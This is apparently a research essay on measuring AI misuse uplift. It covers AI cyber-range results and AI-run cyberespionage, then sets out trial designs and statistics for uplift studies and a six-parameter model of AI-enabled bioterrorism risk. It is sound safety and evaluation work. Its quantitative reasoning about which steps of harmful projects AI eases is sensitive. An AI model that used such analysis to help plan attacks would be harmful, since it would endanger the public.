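AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes the latest test, which used a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could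 be as low as about 78%, but even that would be a very large increase over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no successes.

Amdahl's law puts no useful limit on a project like this, because the AI does every step and leaves no part unaided. The product formula for steps that must all work, with easy retries within each step, describes the project better and also fits the sudden improvement.

These tests measure what AI can do, but uplift also depends on who is using it. An expert who could finish "The Last Ones" in 20 hours mainly saves time, while someone who could never finish it gains the ability to carry out the whole attack, if they can access such a model and direct it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so ordinary users of the public versions should not get the same help.

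### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025, Anthropic described a cyberespionage campaign in which AI agents did most of the work and people stepped in at a few decision points. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, a commentary from the security company Palo Alto Networks, takes the campaign as a sign that attackers no longer need a human. That goes too far if people still made the important decisions. Their part could still take very little time, however. If it took 5% of the hours the whole campaign would need without AI, then by Amdahl's law the campaign could run up to 20 times as fast.

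The campaign shows that AI can do a large share of a real attack, but there is no baseline for comparison. The attackers might have reached the same targets without AI, only more slowly or with more staff. Anthropic detected this campaign, and undetected ones may differ.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on attacks in general in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI made attackers faster and more persistent, and made their attacks cheaper to run, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

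AI can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success without enabling any new kind of attack, because it can make repeated attempts cheaper. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success against any one target, with or without AI. An attacker who can afford to try ten targets has about a 10% chance of at least one success. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, the same budget covers 100 targets and the chance rises to 63%. A study that tested one attack on one target would find no change in the success rate.

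The NCSC also described the attacks as noisy and easy to detect. Under the hazard model, being easy to detect would be a serious weakness if detection ended the attacker's whole project, but it matters less when a blocked attacker can move on to the next target.

The rise took time to become visible. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of weaknesses being discovered. Three weeks later, the agency announced the marked rise. Incident reports lag behind attacks and depend on victims noticing the attacks, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a new AI capability has had no effect.

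Defenders are adopting AI too, which will change the baseline for later attacks. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### How much carries over to physical projects

The evidence about cheap retries applies least to projects that mostly involve physical work. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an actor can afford ten attempts, and AI cuts the cost of the computer-based part of each attempt to a tenth. If that part was 95% of the total cost, the same budget now covers about 69 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to about 50%. If it was only 20%, with the rest spent on materials, equipment and hands-on time, the budget covers 12 attempts and the chance rises to 11%.

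Feedback is also slower when a mistake can stay hidden until a final test. An AI agent that improves by trial and error, as on a cyber range, would then lose much of its advantage.

Evidence from software may also understate AI's effect on harmful projects. Releases on GitHub lag behind code partly because colleagues have to approve changes and developers have to decide whether a new version is worth publishing. Someone working alone on a harmful project doesn't need approval and has to finish only once. Demirer, Musolff and Yang warn that their figures may not apply outside software, the field where generative AI is most advanced.

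Results from software work and cyberattacks apply best to the parts of a physical project that people do on a computer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, wrong advice on one such part held people back, but the AISI tests suggest that such a weakness can disappear within a few model generations. Even with perfect help on those parts, the physical steps would still limit the project, and these results don't show how much AI helps with physical work.

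## How to design a misuse uplift study

Researchers usually run a misuse uplift study to learn whether AI changes how many people finish a harmful project and which steps it helps with. Counting finished projects measures the first effect directly, but requires a large number of participants when few finish. Testing steps separately requires fewer participants, but researchers must then combine the results using assumptions that may be wrong. Doing both lets them use each set of results to correct the other.

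### Outcomes and deadlines

Partial help can make a step faster, make it more reliable, or prevent the failures that waste the most work. A study needs several measurements to distinguish these effects.

| What to record | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the whole project | It measures project uplift directly | Few people finish, so the study must be large |
| Success at each step | People who never finish still provide information | Each step needs its own clear test |
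| Number of attempts | It separates reliability from speed | Someone has to log every failed try |
| Time to each success | Saved time matters when delay can end a project | Times are hard to compare if people work on several steps at once |
| Type of failure | A mistake may cost one step or the whole run, and AI may have caused it | It takes observers or detailed notes |

A study also needs to measure progress from the early steps of a task. Hong and colleagues preregistered markers of partial success, but these came so late in each task that they barely distinguished people who had made good early progress from people who had made almost none. The finer breakdown into 22 steps was much more informative.

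The number of attempts a study allows can change its result a good deal. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) let the ten novices in their pilot start again after a failure. One of the five internet users and three of the five AI users completed all the stages on the first attempt. After the second attempt the totals were three and four, so the AI group's advantage fell from threefold to 1.3-fold. An expert gave people some guidance before they tried again, which may have narrowed the gap further. Groups of five are too small to show whether AI helped, but retries would tend to narrow the gap in a large trial too.

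The deadline has a similar effect. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of completing a step in any given week without AI and a 20% chance with it.

| Time allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 20% | 2-fold | 10 points |
| 8 weeks | 57% | 83% | 1.5-fold | 26 points |
| 30 weeks | 96% | 99.9% | 1.04-fold | 4 points |

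All three rows describe the same AI and the same people. The best deadline is roughly how long a real actor would persist. Since nobody knows that well, it makes sense to run the trial as long as the budget allows and report success week by week, so that readers can apply their own deadline or hazard rate. Long trials are expensive, though. The trial by Hong and colleagues offered each participant 156 hours in the laboratory, nearly 24,000 hours in all.

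### Routes and teams

An actor's uplift depends on the best route with AI and the best route without it, so a study that prescribes one route can miss the gain from switching. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a later version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report one researcher's warning that, although studies have to narrow the possible routes to be feasible, finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

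Letting participants choose their route makes it harder to detect uplift on any one route. If 90 people in each arm split evenly over three routes, only 30 per arm attempt each one, and the chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70% on that route falls from 80% to about 36%. People also pick routes that suit them, so differences between routes may reflect who chose them. Hong and colleagues faced a version of this problem because participants chose which tasks to attempt and when.

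Researchers can get around the problem by measuring choice and execution separately. The choice stage is cheap, so a few hundred people could each choose a route on paper, half of them with AI. A smaller group would then carry out routes that the researchers assign at random. Weighting each route's success rate by the share of people who chose it gives an estimate of uplift when people choose their own route. The estimate leaves out any advantage people get from picking a route they are good at.

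Studying teams is harder because members share what AI tells them, so researchers have to give or withhold AI for whole teams and count each team as one unit in the sample. A trial with two arms of ninety three-person teams would need 540 people. Romero-Severson and colleagues had participants work separately because they were studying the threat from a lone actor, but they note that threats from groups or institutions call for group studies. AI may also affect teams differently from individuals. Specialists can't transfer spare time to one another as easily as one person can move it between steps, and colleagues may catch errors that a lone user of AI would miss. Observing even a few teams would show whether either effect is large enough to justify a full trial.

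### Novices, experts and people in between

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to measure participants' expertise and their skill with AI before assigning them to groups. Randomising separately within each level of expertise and AI skill keeps the groups comparable. The two are worth measuring separately. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

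According to the guidelines, testing whether AI helps experts more than novices takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps on average. This assumes that the difference in uplift between the groups is as large as the average uplift. If the difference is half as large, the study needs sixteen times as many. Most studies can't recruit that many people, so researchers have to decide whom to study first.

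The main reason to start with experts is to get earlier warning. An expert can recognise a good answer, discard a bad one and ask a better follow-up question, so a new AI capability will probably help experts before novices. A developer that waits for novices to complete whole projects may notice the danger only after experts have had the same help for several model generations. Some past attackers were trained scientists, and a person who lacks only one or two pieces of a project is well placed to benefit from partial help.

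Novices may far outnumber experts, but whether AI adds more successes among them depends on their chance of completing each step without it. Suppose a thousand novices attempt a ten-step project for every expert who does, and AI halves the chance of failure on six of the steps. An expert who starts with a 90% chance on each step gains 13.4 percentage points in overall success, or about 0.13 extra successes on average. If the novices start at 50% per step, each gains about one percentage point, and together they add about ten successes. If they start at 10% per step, they add only about 0.003 successes together, and the expert's gain is nearly fifty times as large.

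So the reply is right only for easy projects. The most concerning projects are hard, so it seems better to study experts first, provided that novice studies follow as the models improve. Expert studies would also fill the larger gap in the evidence.

Experts are hard to recruit, however, and they differ from one another much more than novices do. Even for people with only basic coursework, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that more than 7,000 invitations and 2,000 registrations yielded 527 usable participants. A *crossover design* reduces the number needed. Each expert does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and so serves as their own comparison. If r is the correlation between one person's results on the two tasks, then

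people needed in a crossover ÷ people needed in two separate groups = (1 − r) / 2

If each expert does one task with AI and one without, and scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, a study of twenty experts can estimate uplift as precisely as one that splits a hundred experts into two groups. But someone who used AI on the first task may apply what they learned to the second, so this design suits short tasks better than long projects.

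If the same participants work both with and without AI, the order has to be random. In Amazon's study, participants always got AI on the second day and nobody revised a plan without it, so some of the measured change may have come from having another day. A fourth group that revised with only the internet would have shown how much.

### Why end-to-end trials are weak on their own

*End-to-end measurement* means measuring whether people finish the whole project. It needs no theory of how steps combine, but it wastes information when success is rare. An approximate formula for the number of people required is

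people per arm ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success without and with AI. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% risk for new claims, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. The 7.85 then becomes 13.3.

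| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm, 5% risk | People per arm, 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 | 150 |

The first three rows all show doublings. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the project completion rate takes nearly five times as many people as detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the success rate on one step. For comparison, the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

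A wrong guess about the baseline can therefore leave a study with too few participants. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per arm, which would have given 90% power if completion had risen as much as they expected. With the 6.6% baseline they observed, the same calculation gives about 350 per arm to detect a doubling. They suggest larger pilot studies. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues proposed letting AI agents try the tasks first. This is cheap and can expose badly designed tasks, but it does little to predict how often people will succeed.

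Romero-Severson and colleagues would abandon formal testing. They argue that people and settings vary too much for it, and that researchers learn more by recording which mistakes people make. An early version of their pilot partly supports them, since observers noticed the AI telling people to press red buttons on equipment that had none. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting the size of the AI group to one divided by the chance that a real actor gives up after a failure, so 100 people for an actor with a 1% chance of giving up. But an actor's persistence has no obvious connection to how rare success is, and even 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred event at least once. Observation is a good way to learn how AI helps, but researchers still need numbers to tell whether it raises completion.

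Step trials can need more participants than end-to-end trials if each step is analysed separately. Suppose a project has four equally difficult steps, and AI doubles the completion rate from 5% to 10% by helping a little with each. The success rate at each step then rises only from 47% to 56%. Detecting that increase at any one step would take about 490 people per arm, more than the end-to-end trial would need. If everyone attempts all four steps and the results are independent, analysing the steps together reduces this to roughly 120 people per arm. The joint analysis needs fewer people because it records three successes and one failure for someone who fails only the last step, whereas an end-to-end trial records only a failure.

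### What step trials miss

Separate trials of each step can accurately measure AI's effect on every step and still give the wrong estimate of its effect on the whole project. One reason is that some actors are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose AI raises the average chance of success from 50% to 70% on each of four steps. If all actors are alike, the chance of completing all four steps rises from 6% to 24%, or 3.8-fold. Now suppose that half the actors succeed 80% of the time on each step without AI and 90% with it, while the other half go from 20% to 50%. The averages are still 50% and 70%, but the chance of completion rises from 21% to 36%, or only 1.7-fold. Trials that use new participants for each step could not distinguish these cases.

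Testing each step separately can also overestimate success because it misses errors carried from one step to the next. A trial of step 3 normally begins with materials or plans that the researchers know to be good. In a real project, the actor starts with their own output from step 2, which may have passed a check and still be slightly wrong. If AI users succeed 70% of the time with sound inputs but 50% of the time with their own output from the previous step, their chance of completing four steps is about 9% (70% for the first step and 50% for each of the other three), rather than the 24% implied by separate trials.

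Step trials usually also fix the time for each step, which stops people from moving effort from one step to another. In the ten-step project, putting the time AI saved into the four unaided steps tripled the chance of finishing. Trials with a fixed time for every step would not have measured that gain. Fixed times therefore make AI look less useful, whereas faulty handovers can make it look more useful, so researchers cannot apply a general correction afterwards.

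### A combined design

In a hypothetical study of a four-step project, researchers expect AI to raise the success rate on each step from about 50% to 70%. They divide 360 people into three groups.

| Group | People | What they do | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step group | 180 | Attempt all four steps, with AI switched on or off at random for each step | AI's effect on each step, and how far one person's successes go together |
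| Late starters | 60 | Begin at step 3 with sound inputs | What people learn by doing the earlier steps |
| Whole-project group | 120 | Do everything from start to finish, half with AI and half without | Project uplift, including handovers and moved effort |

In the step group, anyone who fails a step receives a sound version of its output and continues. This follows Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to divide a task into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. The trial by Hong and colleagues did this once, giving ready-made components to everyone who attempted the production task, whether or not they had succeeded at assembly.

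Randomising AI access by step has two advantages over giving each person AI throughout or not at all. At each step, about 90 of the 180 people have AI and 90 don't, and no group has to go without AI entirely. More importantly, an unusually able participant will have AI at some steps and not at others. If the AI group for step 1 happens to be slightly abler, the AI group for step 2 usually won't be, whereas in an ordinary trial the same people would raise the AI group's results at every step.

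The drawback is that participants who understood the project better because of AI at step 1 keep that understanding at step 2, when they may not have AI. Researchers can measure this effect because half of the people without AI at step 2 had it at step 1. The design can't reproduce a single long conversation in which AI has a record of everything that has happened so far, which is one reason to include the whole-project group.

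When someone in the step group passes a step, they should be randomized again at the handover, to continue with either their own output or a sound replacement. About 108 of the 180 should pass step 1, so 54 would continue with each. Pooling the three handovers gives about 160 cases per condition, enough to detect a moderate loss from using one's own work.

The researchers then fit one model to all the results:

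log-odds of success = person's ability − difficulty of the step + effect of AI on the step + carry-over from earlier AI use − loss from using one's own output

The *log-odds* is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Hong and colleagues used a simpler model of this kind, with a term for each person's ability and estimates that were partly shared across tasks. After estimating every term, researchers can simulate thousands of people doing the whole project and count how many finish.

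The whole-project group tests that prediction. Its members use their own outputs, divide their time as they like and try again when they fail. Sixty people per arm give 80% power if completion rises from 6% without AI to 24% with it, or from about four finishers to 14. If 12 people finish without AI, the assumption that everyone is alike must be wrong, because a true rate of 6% would produce that result less than once in a thousand trials. If the model already allows for differences in ability and its prediction still fails, the cause is probably handovers, shifts in effort or the choice of method, and the failure records should help researchers tell which.

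Putting all 360 people in the whole-project group would give a more precise estimate of the final completion rate. The combined design gives up some of that precision to learn why the rate changes, which helps predict the rate for a different project, different actors or a different AI.

### How errors grow when steps multiply

If success on a step rises from 50% to 70% in a study with 90 people per arm, the estimated ratio is 1.4, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.8. Multiplying several such estimates widens the interval by an amount that depends on whether their errors are independent.

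| Steps multiplied | Combined ratio | 95% interval, independent errors | 95% interval, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.3 to 6.3 | 1.4 to 10 |
| 10 | 29 | 13 to 63 | 2.4 to 340 |

On a logarithmic scale, the width of the interval around the combined estimate grows with the square root of the number of steps if the errors are independent, and in proportion to the number of steps if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Randomising by step brings a study closer to the independent case. It doesn't remove errors that affect the whole study, such as those caused by using a better-equipped laboratory than a real actor would have or recruiting unusually keen students, and the intervals don't account for these errors.

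The check against whole projects is most necessary but least practical when a project has many steps. If unaided people complete each step half the time, only about one in a thousand would finish a ten-step project. A reasonable substitute is to test overlapping runs of neighbouring steps, such as 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 10. Each run includes real handovers between steps, and enough people should complete it to test the model. This would still miss effects that span the whole project, such as a flaw in the initial plan that appears only at step 9.

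### Cheating and changing models

People assigned to work without AI can often still use it on their phones. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that this makes uplift studies unlike drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. If a fraction c of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the group given AI, the measured difference shrinks by that fraction, and the study needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many people. If one in five control participants does this, a step trial needs about 140 people per arm instead of 90.

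Hong and colleagues supplied the computers and blocked AI sites on them, and only four of the 76 internet users later reported using AI. Other teams have considered an amnesty that would let people admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. The guidelines recommend a main analysis that keeps everyone in their assigned group, with a second estimate for those who followed the rules, because excluding people who cheated could make the two groups less comparable. Large bonuses for success make participants more like determined actors, but they also give the control group more reason to cheat.

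The AI can also change during a study. One interviewee saw a model start refusing more requests while its name stayed the same. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available for the length of the study. Hong and colleagues let participants switch to new models as they appeared. This is closer to what a real actor would do, but the result then applies to the models available during the study rather than to a particular model.

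### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so laboratory studies use a harmless task that requires similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues want such a task to be safe even when people do it wrong, representative of the threat, divisible into segments and possible to score objectively. They also want it to be hard enough that almost nobody succeeds without AI.

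That last criterion is debatable. A task that no one in the control group completes is good for detecting a new capability, but it makes the ratio infinite and gives little information about the baseline. Their own task turned out too easy, and they suggest adding obstacles such as less time or mislabelled samples. If a real actor wouldn't face those obstacles, the study may measure AI's help with puzzles the researchers invented. It seems better to use a hard project with steps of moderate difficulty, so that completion is rare but each step still gives a usable comparison.

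Several things change between the stand-in and the real threat, and they don't all push in the same direction.

- *What the AI knows.* Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, point out that the public information about a dangerous subject can differ in both amount and kind from the information about a harmless one. A model trained on it may be worse at the real subject, but there is no guarantee of that.
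- *What the internet offers.* A common harmless procedure has many guides and videos. If the real one has fewer, the baseline would be lower and the relative uplift could be higher.
- *Safeguards.* A model may help freely with the stand-in and refuse the real request, so a study of the stand-in shows what the AI could contribute without its safeguards.
- *Missing steps.* Volunteers in a ready-made laboratory don't have to obtain materials, keep the work secret or fear arrest, so the hazard rate in a study is close to zero.

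A study can reduce the first of these uncertainties without laboratory work. In a secure setting, vetted experts could compare how accurately an AI answers questions about the stand-in and about the real subject. If the accuracy is similar, the result for the stand-in is easier to trust. The missing steps are harder to deal with, but researchers can add them to the model with a range of assumed values. They should then report how much the estimate of project uplift depends on those assumptions.

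### Keeping results current

A large trial takes so long that the models it tests may be obsolete by the time its results come out. At a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or a few large trials, finding exactly where AI helps or fails, and turning those moments into tests that researchers can run on any new model without human participants. For example, if people in the trial lost weeks because AI misread a photograph, the test would include similar photographs. Rodriguez and colleagues tried an early version of this idea when they checked whether 2026 models still make the mistakes that hindered participants in the 2025 laboratory trial.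 Such tests measure the AI's answers, not what people do with them, so they would need occasional checks against new participants.

The combined design is easier to keep up to date than a purely end-to-end trial. If tests suggest that a new model has improved at only one step, researchers can repeat that step with 180 people and use the new figure to recalculate project uplift. The estimates for the other steps remain usable as long as the participants, the equipment and the internet baseline haven't changed much. After several such updates, the handovers and the division of effort will probably have changed too, so researchers will need a new whole-project group.

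A researcher quoted by Paskov and colleagues distinguished how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. Decisions about releasing a model often depend on this later performance, which even an up-to-date study may not measure. Including some participants with a lot of AI experience gives a rough idea of it.

### What to publish and what to withhold

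Uplift studies often omit basic facts. One interviewee complained that it was hard to tell from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that requires a report to state the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the effect with its interval, the period and the limits of the claim. A result stated this way is much harder to misread than "no significant uplift". For the trial by Hong and colleagues, it might read: among novices working alone for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate for three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9) compared with the internet alone, and any claim about experts, newer models or complete projects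 needs more evidence.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that developers publish the scores of people alone, AI alone and people with AI, along with the uplift ratio and its interval. The AI-alone score helps show how far uplift could grow as people get better at using the model. For a multi-step project, the report should also give the success rates behind each ratio and the correlation between individual participants' results on different steps, because readers need both to calculate project uplift.

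*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a reporting checklist developed with advice from 23 experts. Developers who follow it state which results would have indicated a dangerous capability and which would have ruled one out, which safeguards were active, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. The checklist covers tests of AI models by themselves and gives only preliminary guidance on studies with human participants. Scores reflect how clearly a report describes a test, so a badly designed study could score well.

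The full results of a misuse uplift study should not be published, especially if it uses the combined design. The most valuable product of that design is a list of which steps AI makes easier, which ones still stop people and what kinds of mistakes they make. If the study covers a real threat, an attacker could use that list to decide where to use AI and where to look for other help. The public version can identify the steps by number and give the sample sizes, the success rates with their intervals and the overall result. If even numbered steps would be easy to recognise, it should give only the totals. The step names, AI conversations and detailed failure records belong in a restricted version.

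Withholding details also makes it easier to hide a weak study, so someone outside the team has to see the details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the public report. For Hong and colleagues' trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication, although two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board.

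The guidelines for AI trials rank openness in levels, with independent verification coming after researchers have shared their data and methods. Misuse studies will often need verification without public sharing. A vetted reviewer could hold the plan registered before the trial, rerun the analysis on the full data and confirm that the published figures match. Other researchers still couldn't try their own methods on the data, so a second vetted team with a different view of the risk should also get access.

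## From study results to overall risk and safety thresholds

An uplift study estimates how much AI helps the people who took part. The risk to society also depends on how many other people could use the same help, how many of them would try to cause harm, and what would still stop them. For one group of similar people,

expected successes per year = people in the group × share who try each year × share with the needed skill × share who get past every other barrier

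Suppose 100 people a year attempt a project, 1% of them have the skill, and one in ten of those gets past the other barriers. On average that is 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. Suppose AI then raises the share with the skill to 3%, and twice as many people try because they hear that the project has become easier. The average rises sixfold, to 0.6 a year. A trial would have shown only a threefold increase, because its participants don't decide whether to attempt a real project. The other barriers reduce the absolute increase but don't affect the ratio, and neither do the unaided steps of a project.

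### Righetti's six-parameter model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies this reasoning to individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The report, published by the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
- what share could make a known virus in a working laboratory
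- what share of those would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it
- how many try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- how many people such an epidemic kills

The main scenario assumes two test results. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months by ten percentage points. In the other test, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's central values, with arrows marking where the scenario changes them. The last row gives their product, using a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

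| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the laboratory skill | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Contribution to the yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

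(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculations use the figures as success rates.)

The contributions add up to a 0.16% chance of an epidemic each year without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti's simulations, which draw each parameter from a range, give 0.15% and 1.05%. With AI, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely try.

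Changing the central values one at a time shows where the sevenfold increase comes from.

| What changes | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% | None |
| Graduates' skill only | 0.47% | 2.9-fold |
| Skill in all three groups | 0.69% | 4.2-fold |
| Attempts by people without PhDs only | 0.20% | 1.3-fold |
| Skill and attempts together | 1.14% | 7-fold |

The ten-point rise that a trial could measure accounts for less than a threefold increase in risk. The rest of the increase depends on judgments about people the trial would not include and about the number of attempts, which no trial can measure. Doubling the number of attempts by people without PhDs adds little to the baseline risk, because people with PhDs account for about three-quarters of it. Once AI has given many more people the skill, the same doubling adds nearly half a percentage point.

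The chance that a release becomes an epidemic stays at 20% throughout. In a second scenario, where AI also helps at that stage, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because the epidemics are worse.

### Intervals and reviewers

The 90% interval is 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% a year with AI. Much of the uncertainty is about factors that AI doesn't affect, such as how many people try today, and an error in one of these moves both estimates in the same direction. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

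Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion a year. These figures are averages over many years with no deaths and a rare year with a very large number. They also depend on how the simulations are summarised. For example, multiplying the 1.05% chance by the central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic would give about 26,000 a year.

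Six subject experts and five *superforecasters* (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their median was a rise from 0.1% a year (interval 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), with 8,000 expected deaths instead of 14,000. Among the experts alone, the rise was only threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Some individual reviewers' intervals did not overlap. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, which may have pulled their answers towards those numbers, so the agreement between the medians is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

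### Testing the assumptions about attempts

The evidence for the attempt rate is some of the weakest in the model. Historical comparisons suggested 0.01 to 0.1 attempts per million people a year, while some survey answers were as high as 100. Public records omit plots that people abandoned or that police never publicised.

If the rate is wrong by the same factor for every group, both estimates change but the sevenfold increase doesn't. That increase depends on how willing PhDs are to try compared with everyone else, and Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates.

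| PhDs' attempt rate compared with graduates' | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.05% | 0.92% | 17-fold |
| 10 times as high | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7-fold |
| 100 times as high | 1.25% | 3.31% | 2.7-fold |

The last row has the smallest relative increase but the largest absolute increase, so a company that looked only at relative increases would rank the most dangerous case as the least concerning.

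The doubling of attempts is also a judgment. Righetti reasons that a project expected to take a year with a 1% chance of success attracts fewer people than one expected to take three months with a 20% chance. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much attempts would rise. Risk would increase 4.2-fold if attempts did not rise at all, and about 15-fold if they rose fivefold among people without PhDs. The number of attempts depends as much on what people believe about AI as on what it can do, since someone may try because of an exaggerated news story, or never learn that the help exists.

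Records of AI use may eventually provide better evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. This is a reason to take trained people seriously as potential actors. But the report doesn't establish how many of them intended harm, and a rate can't be calculated from it without a count of those who went unnoticed. Monitoring also makes actors who use AI easier to catch, which could offset some of the help they get from it.

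### Testing independence and persistence

As reviewers of an earlier draft pointed out, people who get through the laboratory stage are probably more capable than average, so the model's second and third parameters are not independent. Righetti therefore set their chance of overcoming the other obstacles higher than the roughly 20% estimated for novices in general.

AI weakens that selection, because people of more ordinary ability now get through the laboratory stage. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this, which is why the 26% stays the same in the scenario. Planning help matters a good deal, even though it doesn't raise any number in the table. If planning help had no effect and the rate for everyone without a PhD fell to 20%, the overall increase would be 5.7-fold instead of sevenfold.

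A larger problem is that many people give up. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in at least a month, 32% last three months, 16% last six and 8% last a year. In a related survey, the median forecast was that graduates without AI would succeed 0.8% of the time after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining the two gives an average success rate of about 1%, with more than half of the successes coming from the 8% who last at least a year.

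On these figures, AI that doubled everyone's speed would roughly double the share who succeed, because people who quit after six months would have made twelve months' progress at their original speed. Raising the share from 1% to 11% through speed alone would require everyone to work at least 11 times as fast.

The same figures give reason to doubt that a trial's result applies directly to the population, as the scenario assumes. Volunteers who stay for three months are unlike would-be attackers, two-thirds of whom give up sooner. If AI added ten points for everyone who lasted three months and nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by 3.2 points, and the increase would be about 4.4-fold instead of sevenfold. The true increase is probably between those two, because some people would succeed quickly with AI's help.

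None of this describes AI models that anyone has tested in a laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper limit for the change in completion was 6.9 percentage points, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of Righetti's ten points. The comparison is rough because the trial used easier, separate tasks and less educated participants, and AI has improved a lot since.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic's thresholds require

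AI companies define levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards, and judge whether each new model has reached one. They don't usually base these decisions on an estimate of yearly risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of biological and chemical capability. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the process through connected equipment without a human. Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, small gains from one model to the next add up toward the "High" threshold.

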